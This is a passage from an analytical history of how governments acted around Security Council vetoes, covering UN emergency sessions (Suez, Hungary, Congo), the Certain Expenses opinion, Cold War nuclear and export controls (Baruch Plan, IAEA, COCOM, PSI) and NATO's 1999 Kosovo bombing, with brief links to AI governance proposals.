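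Lester Pearson, Canada's secretary of state for external affairs, abstained. He thought a ceasefire would not last unless the UN did something to support it, and proposed an international force. On 4 November the Assembly gave Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, 48 hours to produce a plan. The next day it set up a command under a Canadian general, E. L. M. Burns, who already led the UN's truce observers in the region. By 7 November it had approved operating principles for the UN Emergency Force by 64 votes to none. Britain and France voted for them, while the Soviet Union abstained and called the force contrary to the Charter.

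UN Peacekeeping's history of the force describes the principles that governed it. The commander answered to the UN and not to any one government. The permanent members could not send troops. The soldiers would supervise the ceasefire and the withdrawal, but would not try to change the military balance or control Egyptian territory. Most importantly, they could enter Egypt only with its government's consent, because the Assembly has no power to impose troops on anyone.

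Egypt wanted to know what the force would do near the canal and how long it would stay. Hammarskjöld assured its government that the force could not remain if Egypt withdrew its consent. Egypt agreed on 14 November, and the first soldiers flew in the next day. Nasser had objected to Canadian, Danish and Norwegian troops because their countries belonged to NATO, but he gave way when Hammarskjöld insisted. Ten countries sent contingents, and the force reached its planned strength of about 6,000 in February 1957.

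Britain and France stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November, but on 24 November all of the British troops and two-thirds of the French were still in Egypt. Both governments said they would withdraw their troops once the UN force could do its job.

### The run on sterling

By then Britain was running out of dollars. The Bank of England kept the pound at a fixed rate of $2.80 by selling dollars from its reserves, and it believed markets would expect a devaluation if they fell below $2 billion. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) describes a slow drain through October that became a speculative attack once the invasion began. Britain's trade was in surplus and its economic policies were reasonably sound, but the war had made holders of sterling nervous.

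Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, hoped that the United States would lend Britain money or support a large loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On 22 November he telegraphed his American counterpart, George Humphrey, that the losses had grown much worse since the intervention, according to The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*. He also sent word that a collapse of sterling could help communism triumph. Humphrey replied that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

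Macmillan's deadline was 4 December, when he would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On 3 December the cabinet agreed to withdraw its troops by 22 December. At a meeting that day Humphrey, who had been resisting a large IMF loan, suddenly proposed one of $1.3 billion. The IMF approved the loan a week later, with $561 million available at once and $739 million on call, according to Hansard (1956), the record of British parliamentary debates. The last British and French soldiers left on schedule.

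The timing leaves little doubt that the financial pressure mattered, but Britain had other reasons to stop. Its public was divided, Egypt had blocked the canal, and on 5 November Soviet leaders had threatened to intervene and to use weapons of mass destruction against London and Paris. Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* reports that the threats alarmed American officials, who had intelligence of Soviet forces gathering in Syria. France faced no comparable run on its currency but left at the same time as Britain, probably because it could not continue a joint operation alone. Israel held out until March 1957, when it withdrew under American pressure and UN troops took over its positions.

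### Hungary

Soviet troops were meanwhile suppressing a revolt in Hungary. It had begun with student protests on 23 October. A new government under Imre Nagy soon promised free elections, and on 1 November Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact and asked the UN to help protect its neutrality. Early on 4 November Soviet forces attacked Budapest. The Soviet Union vetoed a US draft resolution in the Council demanding that it stop the attack, and the Council then called an emergency special session of the Assembly despite the Soviet vote against it. The Assembly met that afternoon, hours after it had asked Hammarskjöld to plan the force for Egypt.

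The Assembly used stronger words than it had about Suez. By 50 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions, it condemned the use of Soviet troops in Hungary, called on the Soviet Union to withdraw them, and asked the Soviet and Hungarian governments to admit UN observers. UNU-CPR's *2nd emergency special session* (2024) summarises four more resolutions, passed within six days, that repeated these demands and asked for relief supplies and help for the refugees. About 200,000 Hungarians fled, and the UN's refugee agency and many governments helped them. But Soviet troops did not leave, and the new government they had installed under János Kádár kept the observers out.

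In January 1957 the Assembly set up a Special Committee of delegates from Australia, Ceylon, Denmark, Tunisia and Uruguay to take testimony "in Hungary and elsewhere". Neither Hungary nor the Soviet Union cooperated, so the committee worked without access to Hungary. It heard 111 witnesses, mostly refugees, in New York and several European cities, and reported that June. UNU-CPR's *Special Committee* (2024) calls it the first UN commission with a mandate to investigate a specific conflict, although the Security Council had sent investigators to Greece ten years earlier.

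The Assembly endorsed the report on 14 September 1957 in a resolution titled *Question considered by the second emergency special session of the General Assembly*. The Assembly accepted the committee's conclusion that the revolt had been a spontaneous national uprising. It also found that the Soviet Union had imposed the Kádár government by force and carried out mass deportations, and condemned both. The Soviet Union and Hungary had been calling the revolt a fascist counter-revolution, and the witnesses' evidence made that harder to believe abroad. Neither the report nor the resolution protected anyone in Hungary. Kádár's government hanged Nagy in June 1958, the Assembly dropped the question in 1962, and the last Soviet troops left in 1991.

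### Why the Assembly succeeded in one case and failed in the other

In both cases the Assembly met within days, under the same procedure, and told a permanent member to withdraw, so the difference in outcome came from outside the Assembly.

Britain needed American dollars, and the United States was willing to withhold them. No country had similar leverage over the Soviet Union, which traded little with the West and had no freely traded currency for speculators to attack. The Western powers could have threatened force, but President Dwight Eisenhower would not risk a nuclear war over a country that the Soviet Union treated as part of its defences.

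The two host governments also differed in whether they wanted the UN there. Egypt's government survived the invasion and invited the UN in. In Hungary, the Soviet army removed the government that had asked for help, and the new government had strong reasons to keep witnesses out. An invader that replaces the host government can therefore keep the UN out.

At Suez, the United States could have refused to support sterling without an Assembly vote, but the vote probably made refusing easier. It let the United States oppose its two closest allies in the name of 64 governments rather than alongside Moscow, and it gave Humphrey a clear condition for his loan. The UN force had a more practical effect. In their messages of 3 December, Britain and France said they could leave because an effective UN force was arriving, and did not mention the pound.

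The operation ended after Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967 and asked the UN force to leave. The remaining 3,378 soldiers began to withdraw, and Egypt and Israel were at war again within weeks.

### The Congo

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within two weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had returned and the mineral-rich province of Katanga had declared independence. The Council agreed to send a UN force, which grew to nearly 20,000 soldiers.

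The agreement did not last. In September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, who had accepted Soviet military help, and Lumumba refused to go. Moscow accused Hammarskjöld of taking the Western side, and on 17 September it vetoed a draft supporting his conduct of the mission. The Council then called the Assembly into its fourth emergency special session. Three days later the Assembly asked Hammarskjöld to continue with "vigorous action" and asked governments to send military aid only through the UN. No member voted against the resolution, but the Soviet bloc abstained. The Assembly also arranged for a group of African and Asian countries to try to reconcile the Congolese factions.

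In the Congo, the Assembly sustained an existing operation rather than creating one. The Council's original resolution had no expiry date, so the Soviet veto could not have ended the mission. The veto could have left Hammarskjöld without political support while the largest force the UN had yet fielded became involved in a civil war, but the Assembly gave him that support. The Assembly could not prevent the war or save Lumumba, whom his enemies murdered in January 1961. That February, the Council was able to agree again and authorised force, as a last resort, to prevent civil war. UN troops ended Katanga's secession in 1963 and left the next year.

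### Who pays: the World Court and the crisis of 1964

Both forces were expensive, and some members refused to pay. The Soviet Union paid for neither, and France would not pay for the one in the Congo. On 20 December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the money it had authorised for Egypt and the Congo counted as "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17 of the Charter. If it did, the Assembly could bill every member for a share.

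The real dispute was over the Assembly's powers. The Soviet government argued that only the Council could create a military force, so member states did not have to pay for one that the Assembly had set up illegally. France argued that the Assembly's resolutions on peace and security were recommendations, and that the Assembly could not make them binding by charging member states for the cost of carrying them out.

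On 20 July 1962 the judges decided by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the UN. UNU-CPR's *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024) sets out the main reasoning in their opinion, known as *Certain Expenses*. The majority held that the Council's "primary" responsibility for peace is not exclusive, and that the "action" Article 11 reserves for the Council means only coercive or enforcement action. They reasoned that the Assembly could create the force in Egypt under Article 14 because it had come with Egypt's consent and coerced nobody. They also found that the operation in the Congo was not an enforcement action against any state. They held that money the UN spends on its own purposes is an expense of the UN, even when it goes to soldiers. The Soviet, French and Polish judges were among the five who dissented.

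The opinion is still the main legal basis for the Assembly's actions when a veto blocks the Council. The Assembly can set up working bodies, including armed ones, and charge members for them, as long as it does not impose these bodies on an unwilling state. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the Soviet Union and France still did not pay after the Assembly accepted this one.

Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes as much as two years' contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly. By the autumn of 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much, and France was about to. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply the rule, but Soviet officials hinted that their country might leave the UN if that happened.

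When the Assembly opened on 1 December 1964, delegates avoided a decision by agreeing to take up only questions they could settle without a vote. They even filled seats on the Security Council through private consultations. The session ended the following February with most of its work undone. In August 1965 the US ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that the United States would no longer insist on applying Article 19, but that if others could refuse to pay for operations they disliked, it reserved the right to do the same.

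After that, governments generally left peacekeeping forces to the Council, where a permanent member could veto an operation before it incurred any costs. The Assembly last authorised a new armed force in 1962, a small one for western New Guinea, which the Netherlands was handing over to Indonesia.

### Eleven emergency sessions and a standing debate

Governments kept using Uniting for Peace to call meetings. The Assembly had opened eleven emergency special sessions by March 2026.

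| Session | Subject | Vetoes that preceded it | Called by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 1956 | Suez | United Kingdom, France | Council |
| 2nd, 1956 | Hungary | Soviet Union | Council |
| 3rd, 1958 | Lebanon and Jordan | Soviet Union | Council |
| 4th, 1960 | Congo | Soviet Union | Council |
| 5th, 1967 | Six-Day War | None | UN members |
| 6th, 1980 | Afghanistan | Soviet Union | Council |
| 7th, 1980 to 1982 | Palestine | United States | UN members |
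| 8th, 1981 | Namibia | France, United Kingdom, United States | UN members |
| 9th, 1982 | Golan Heights | United States | Council |
| 10th, 1997 onwards | East Jerusalem and the occupied Palestinian territory | United States | UN members |
| 11th, 2022 onwards | Ukraine | Russia | Council |

The United States had designed the procedure for an Assembly in which it could nearly always find a majority. Dozens of former colonies then joined the UN, and from 1980 other governments repeatedly used the procedure against American vetoes. Sessions also became longer, because since 1980 the Assembly has often adjourned them and resumed them when members asked. The procedure was meant for emergencies that required a meeting within 24 hours, but one session has been open since 1997.

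Governments have also ignored the procedure when they could have tried it. They called no emergency session over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 or the war in Syria. They need the procedure less than they did in 1950, because the Assembly now meets throughout the year.

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly decided to hold a debate automatically after every veto. Liechtenstein led the work on the resolution, and members adopted it without a vote. Its 83 sponsors included France, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member that casts a veto may speak first in the debate. It does not have to explain its veto, but in the thirteen debates held by the end of 2025, every permanent member that had cast one chose to speak.

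Some governments find these meetings less useful than their supporters had hoped. Brazil complained in November 2024 that they had often given delegates a platform to "amplify accusations", according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*. Russia said at the same meeting that it wanted a clear division of labour between the Council and the Assembly. The 2022 rule requires members to meet but not to adopt anything. Scholars have suggested a standing working group that would consider a draft resolution after every veto. A UN official interviewed by Security Council Report warned that this might only add bureaucracy to work that willing governments already do themselves.

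## 1946 to 2003: Controlling dangerous technology without Council agreement

In its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls on the technology behind the bombs that the United States had dropped on Japan the previous August. The Commission reported to the Security Council, and its twelve members were Canada and the eleven countries then on the Council. The Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any plan that needed the Council's approval.

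### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made bomb fuel in dangerous quantities. Governments could operate research reactors and other safer facilities under licence from the Authority. Baruch (1946) argued in *The Baruch Plan* that this would make inspection easier, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant would need no further proof of a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

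Baruch also wanted to guarantee that violators would be punished. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), the officials and scientists who had drafted the basis of the plan that spring unanimously opposed this addition. They thought it was politically unworkable and that the Authority's purpose was to give warning. They estimated that a government that seized one of its plants would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, and other countries could go to war in that time. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months.

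Wu recalls that in 1945 the United States had insisted on a veto because it would not let anyone order its forces into action without its consent. It now offered to give up that protection in atomic cases. This was a small sacrifice because it usually had a majority in the Council, but the veto was the Soviet Union's only protection against sanctions or a war that the other members authorised.

US officials argued that states would accept the rule freely, by treaty, and that it would leave the veto intact on every other subject. They also suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for atomic war. Governments could then have relied on Article 51, making the fight over the veto less important.

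Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. All governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. They would pass laws against violations within six months. Committees would meanwhile work on how to exchange scientific information and check compliance. The permanent members would keep their veto in the Security Council.

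Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Washington would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls because American forces were demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more.

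At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko called the proposed Authority a kind of "international trust" that American companies would run as they liked. He argued that control made no sense until governments had agreed to ban the weapon. He answered the objection that a government might break the ban by saying that a government might break any treaty. This answer was weak because a government could build the weapon in secret and use it once to great effect.

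The two sides moved closer on inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned Moscow in October 1946 that it seemed to oppose any verification. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. The two governments still disagreed over who would own the dangerous plants, when the Americans would disarm and whether a permanent member could veto punishment.

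The commission adopted the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) reports that the Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clause to show how far the members agreed on everything else, but did not press the idea.

Dropping the clause probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But the clause gave the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse, because it could say it was defending the Charter.

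### The veto of June 1948

In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked. The United States then asked the Council to approve the majority's plan, expecting a veto. In a telegram of instructions, the U.S. State Department (1948) called a favourable Soviet vote "unlikely" and set out what to do after a negative one. American diplomats wanted the debate over before July, when Soviet Ukraine would take the Council's presidency, followed by the Soviet Union in August. They also wanted a public record of Soviet opposition to use in the General Assembly that autumn.

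The UN Security Council voted on 22 June, at its *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). Dmytro Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, complained that the Americans wanted to control materials instead of the people who ordered bombs. He compared them to Chicago butchers who, faced with a ban on slaughtering cattle, insisted on first regulating the ore used to make their knives. Nine members voted for the American draft, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. Canada then proposed simply sending the reports to the Assembly, which passed by nine votes to none, with the same two countries abstaining.

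In November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan as the necessary basis for control and told the commission to keep working, but the endorsement did not give anyone access to Soviet laboratories. The talks stopped in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and the Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

### An atomic agency without Moscow, then with it

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the Assembly. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for power, medicine and research. Eisenhower hoped to begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. The agency he proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) identifies the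 IAEA as a model for some proposed AI oversight bodies.

US officials first negotiated privately with the Soviet Union. In April 1954 Molotov said that before governments discussed peaceful uses, they must promise never to use nuclear weapons. The United States refused because it relied on those weapons to deter a Soviet attack. Molotov also pointed out that a power reactor makes material for bombs, so an agency that spread reactors could spread weapons too. The Americans replied that experts could find ways to detect the diversion of material to weapons, and in August 1955 specialists from six countries, including the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss how.

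By then the United States had decided not to wait, and in the summer of 1954 it started drafting a statute with Britain and Canada, according to the U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956). It added France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal, so that the group included every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc. The eight governments planned to create the agency once eight countries had ratified the statute, including at least three of Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, so none of the five could block it alone. The final statute required 18 ratifications but still needed only three of those five.

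The Soviet Union softened its position as the agency became more likely to go ahead without it, because it did not want to leave the world's civilian atomic programmes to American influence. In November 1954 it dropped its demand for a prior promise on nuclear weapons. In July 1955 it offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissile material, and on 1 October it accepted the eight-power draft, with amendments, as a basis for talks.

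Many governments in the Assembly also resented having no part in the drafting. Later that October the United States invited Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to join the group, partly to stop the Soviet government from calling the meeting itself. The twelve agreed on a new draft in April 1956. In New York, 81 countries adopted the final text on 23 October (Goldschmidt, 1977, *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The statute took effect in July 1957.

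The small group had kept the work moving, but Soviet participation gave the agency access to far more of the world. It also meant accepting a weaker institution than the one Baruch had proposed. Fischer judges in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind, including shrinking the superpowers' stocks of bomb material, was likely to be achieved soon.

### What inspectors can do, and where their reports go

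At first the agency could inspect only projects it had helped or activities that governments had asked it to inspect. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) quote the Soviet delegate's view that no country should have to accept controls that infringed its sovereignty, and that a promise of peaceful use and regular reports would be enough. He also said inspections would make sense only if they covered countries supplying nuclear material as well as those receiving it.

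The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 greatly expanded nuclear inspection. Its members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are also the Council's permanent members. They have no such duty, although each has volunteered some facilities for inspection.

A government declares its nuclear material to the agency and reports any changes. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check these accounts, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. An unexplained shortage may mean someone has diverted material to a weapon. This method works poorly if a government never declares a site. Iraq hid much of its bomb programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries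 that accept it.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board now has 35 member countries, and none has a veto. It must report the violation to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and call on the government to correct it. If the government does not comply in time, the Board can cut off the agency's help, demand the return of material it supplied, and suspend the country's membership rights. Bechhoefer and Stein note that a government cannot delay these penalties by starting a legal dispute. The agency's powers are slightly greater than *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests when it says that the agency has no authority to act directly and simply provides information. But the penalties do little harm to a country that can run a nuclear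 programme without the agency's help.

Only the Council can impose sanctions on behalf of all countries, so the most serious cases still go there, where a permanent member can use its veto to protect the violator. The Soviet Union insisted on reports to the Council, which the United States had also suggested in its first outline, in March 1954. Neither country wanted to give a new agency the power to punish states.

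The results have depended on the permanent members. After exiles exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In February 2003 the Board reported North Korea, but China resisted Council action, and the Council adopted sanctions only after missile and nuclear tests in 2006. In June 2011, after inspectors had investigated, the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China opposed any response, and the Council never voted on one because a veto was expected.

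### COCOM: withholding the goods

In November 1949 the United States and several West European governments secretly agreed to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, began work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO allies except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

COCOM had no treaty because European governments wanted to avoid parliamentary battles over one, especially in France and Italy, where the communist parties were large. Officials agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. Changes to the lists also needed every member's agreement.

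Nobody had sought such an embargo from the Council, where the Soviet Union would certainly have vetoed it. The participating countries did not need a mandate to refuse a sale. Czechoslovakia challenged the American export controls under the 1947 world trade agreement, which has an exception for national security. The other parties rejected its complaint in June 1949 by 17 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

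The main weakness was disagreement among the members. From 1952 they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, but Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the business, and most of the others soon did the same. The United States had more influence than its partners because it could threaten to cut off aid and, later, to punish companies that re-exported American technology. But in 1982, when it used sanctions to try to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American designs, European governments told the firms to honour their contracts. President Ronald Reagan dropped the sanctions within months.

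COCOM probably slowed the Soviet Union most in computing and electronics, where products changed quickly and factories needed foreign machinery and spare parts. The Soviet bloc's Ryad computers, copied from a family of machines IBM had announced in 1964, appeared only in the early 1970s. The embargo can explain only part of that delay, because Soviet factories also struggled to mass-produce reliable components, and copying an American design meant starting years behind it.

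The leaks are easier to document. In 1981 and 1982 a Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of papers showing that Soviet agencies were stealing Western technology on a large scale or buying it through front companies. But in late 1983 customs officers in West Germany and in Sweden, which was not a COCOM member, seized American VAX computers on their way to the Soviet Union through South Africa.

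The best-known breach of COCOM's controls involved companies in two member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls. The sellers falsely described the machines on their export papers. COCOM had no inspectors, and a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal exposed it in 1985. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though some quieter models had appeared before the machines arrived.

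The members dissolved COCOM in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia as a member. Like COCOM, it updates its control lists by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. COCOM had avoided that problem, as NATO did, by excluding its main target, the Soviet Union.

### The *So San* and the Proliferation Security Initiative

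COCOM members could refuse to sell their own goods, but they could do little about a sale between two non-members. On 9 December 2002, Spanish warships stopped the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea. It was flying no flag, and under the law of the sea a warship may board a vessel it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. Marines found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement.

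Yemen's government said it had bought the missiles and wanted them delivered. No treaty or Council resolution prohibited the sale, and the ship turned out to be registered in Cambodia. Two days later the United States let it go. The White House said it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the cargo. Yemen was also a partner against al-Qaeda, which gave the United States a political reason to release the ship.

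President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003. Eleven governments launched it, and on 4 September they published a Statement of Interdiction Principles. They promised to share intelligence quickly, strengthen their own laws and act against shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. They also agreed to search suspect ships flying their own flags or entering their ports and waters, consider letting other governments board their ships, and turn away or inspect suspect aircraft. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget. More than 100 governments have endorsed the principles, including Russia, which joined in 2004, but China has not.

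Every step must be consistent with national and international law, so the initiative creates no new legal powers. On the high seas, a foreign ship is generally under the authority of the state whose flag it flies. The United States therefore signed ship-boarding agreements with eleven countries, starting in 2004 with Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest shipping registries. Under both agreements, if one government asks to board a ship and gets no answer within two hours, it may treat the silence as consent. The flag state can still refuse, and it normally decides what happens to the ship and its cargo.

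An incident in May 2011 shows the value and the limits of such consent. A US destroyer followed the *Light*, a ship from North Korea that American officials suspected of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. The ship flew the flag of Belize, which gave the Americans permission to board. The captain refused to let them on, and they did not use force, but the ship turned around and went home.

Supporters of the initiative often cite the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya in October 2003. Its owner agreed to send it to Italy, where officials removed the parts. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure may have contributed to this decision, but Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. John Wolf, then a senior US nonproliferation official, later said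 the operation was separate from the initiative. Close cooperation among a few governments would probably have been enough to stop the ship.

The initiative's founders chose arrangements that did not depend on the Council because China was likely to oppose new powers to stop ships there, though no veto had been cast. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, but only after the United States had dropped language on interdiction to satisfy China. The resolution requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The legal gap that led to the *So San*'s release remained until October 2006, when the Council banned North Korea from exporting missiles and other countries from buying them. China voted for that ban days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

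### What each achieved without the target's consent

| Body | What blocked or discouraged action through the Council | What states could do without the target's consent | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | Actual Soviet veto, June 1948 | Write a plan and win the Assembly's support | The Soviet Union would not join |
| IAEA | No veto; deadlock in US-Soviet talks | Found an agency, report violations and withdraw its help | Inspectors need access from the host government |
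| COCOM | No vote; a Soviet veto was certain | Refuse to sell their own technology | Smuggling, other suppliers and disagreement among members |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | No vote; Chinese opposition was likely | Search ships in their own ports or under their own flags | Other states' control of their ships at sea |

COCOM put the most sustained pressure on an unwilling state, because its members made many of the goods the Soviet Union wanted. The IAEA could learn much more about what was happening inside a country, but North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced a month later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

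## 1999 to 2003: Kosovo, Iraq and force without a mandate

Governments can withhold their own goods without a mandate, but Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids them to use force against another state except in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. Western governments went to war over Kosovo in 1999 and in Iraq in 2003 with no armed attack to respond to and no explicit Council mandate.

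### Kosovo: three resolutions, none authorising force

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, the larger part of what remained of Yugoslavia. Most of the province's people were ethnic Albanians, and President Slobodan Milosevic had ended its autonomy. By 1998 a guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, was attacking the Serbian police, and Yugoslav forces were driving Albanian civilians from their homes.

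France, Germany, Italy, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States handled the diplomacy through the Contact Group, an informal body formed in 1994 over the war in Bosnia. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Yugoslavia in March 1998 at the group's request. In September the Council found a threat to peace in the region and demanded a ceasefire. In October it endorsed a deal in which Milosevic, under threat of NATO air strikes, agreed to withdraw forces and admit unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

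The Council adopted all three resolutions under Chapter VII, but none of them allowed "all necessary means", its usual phrase for authorising force. Russia voted for the first two and abstained on the third, while China abstained on all three. *The Kosovo Crisis*, a legal case study by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, notes that both governments said the resolutions authorised no force, and that no other Council member objected at the time. NATO governments therefore expected a veto and never put a request for force to a vote.

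The truce broke down as guerrillas took over positions that Yugoslav troops had left and the troops came back. On 15 January 1999, the troops killed 45 people in the village of Račak. The Contact Group called both sides to talks at Rambouillet in France. The Albanians eventually signed its peace plan, but Yugoslavia refused.

On 23 March NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, ordered air strikes. In a statement published by NATO, he spoke of a "moral duty" to stop the repression but named no legal basis. Thirteen of the 19 allies contributed aircraft, according to *Archive for the month of March 1999* (1999). Greece took no part in the strikes and repeatedly asked for a halt, but it did not use its power to block them.

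The allies agreed on the bombing but not on why it was lawful. Belgium and Britain claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, which would allow states to use force to stop mass atrocities. France relied on Yugoslavia's breaches of the Council's resolutions. Germany's foreign minister had told parliament the previous October that NATO's decision must not become a precedent. Michael Matheson, a former US State Department lawyer whom Franchini and Tzanakopoulos quote, later described the allies' vagueness about the legal basis as a practical choice. Many allies, including the United States, did not accept a right of humanitarian intervention and did not want to create a doctrine that others could misuse.

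### The vote of 26 March 1999

Russia called an urgent Council meeting as the bombing began. Its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, warned that "the virus of a unilateral approach could spread", according to the United Nations' *NATO Action Against Serbian Military Targets Prompts Divergent Views* (1999). The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, said that a government in this position would always prefer a Council resolution. But he argued that the Netherlands could not sit back and let a catastrophe happen because the "rigid interpretation" of one or two members had put a resolution out of reach.

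Two days later Belarus, India and Russia proposed a resolution calling the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and demanding that it stop immediately. The Council rejected it by 12 votes to 3, as the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) records. China, Namibia and Russia voted for it. The five NATO members on the Council voted against it, as did Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses* (Miller, 1999) reports that diplomats expressed surprise at the size of the defeat.

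This vote did not amount to approval of the war after the fact, although some of the war's supporters have treated it that way. The Council can authorise force only by adopting a resolution, and several members opposed the Russian text because it ignored what Yugoslavia had done. The day before the vote, the Rio Group of Latin American states, which included Argentina and Brazil, had expressed regret over the bombing as contrary to Article 53 of the Charter. The Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 114 members, called for an immediate end to hostilities on 9 April. NATO governments could have taken the matter to the General Assembly, but given this opposition they might well have failed to win two-thirds of the votes.

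Yugoslavia also sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice. The judges said they were "profoundly concerned" about the use of force, but found that they had no jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the war was lawful.

### "Illegal but legitimate"

The allies had expected the bombing to last a few days, but it lasted 78. *The Kosovo Report* (2000) estimates that about 10,000 people died in Kosovo during and just after the bombing, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces, and that some 863,000 civilians fled the province or were driven out. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, a group of private experts that Sweden's prime minister had launched, wrote the report and also counted about 500 documented civilian deaths from the bombing.

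Most of the killing and expulsion therefore happened after NATO had intervened to prevent it, which gives critics their best factual argument. The commission found that the expulsions were systematic and that the air campaign did not provoke them. But it accepted that the bombing had created conditions that made such an operation feasible, and that NATO had underestimated an obvious risk.

The commission concluded that the war was "illegal but legitimate". It considered the war illegal because the Council had not approved it beforehand, but justified because diplomacy was exhausted and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. It named Russia's rigid commitment to veto any enforcement as the main factor that had forced NATO to act without a mandate.

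The first reason is open to dispute, because the commission itself described the diplomacy of 1998 as confused and full of mixed signals. Even so, it saw little chance of a settlement, since the two sides' minimum demands were irreconcilable. The second reason concerns the outcome, which no government could have known in March 1999. For future cases the commission proposed three tests that governments could apply in advance:

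- civilians are suffering from severe human rights violations or the collapse of government
- the intervention is committed above all to protecting them directly
- it has a reasonable chance of ending the catastrophe

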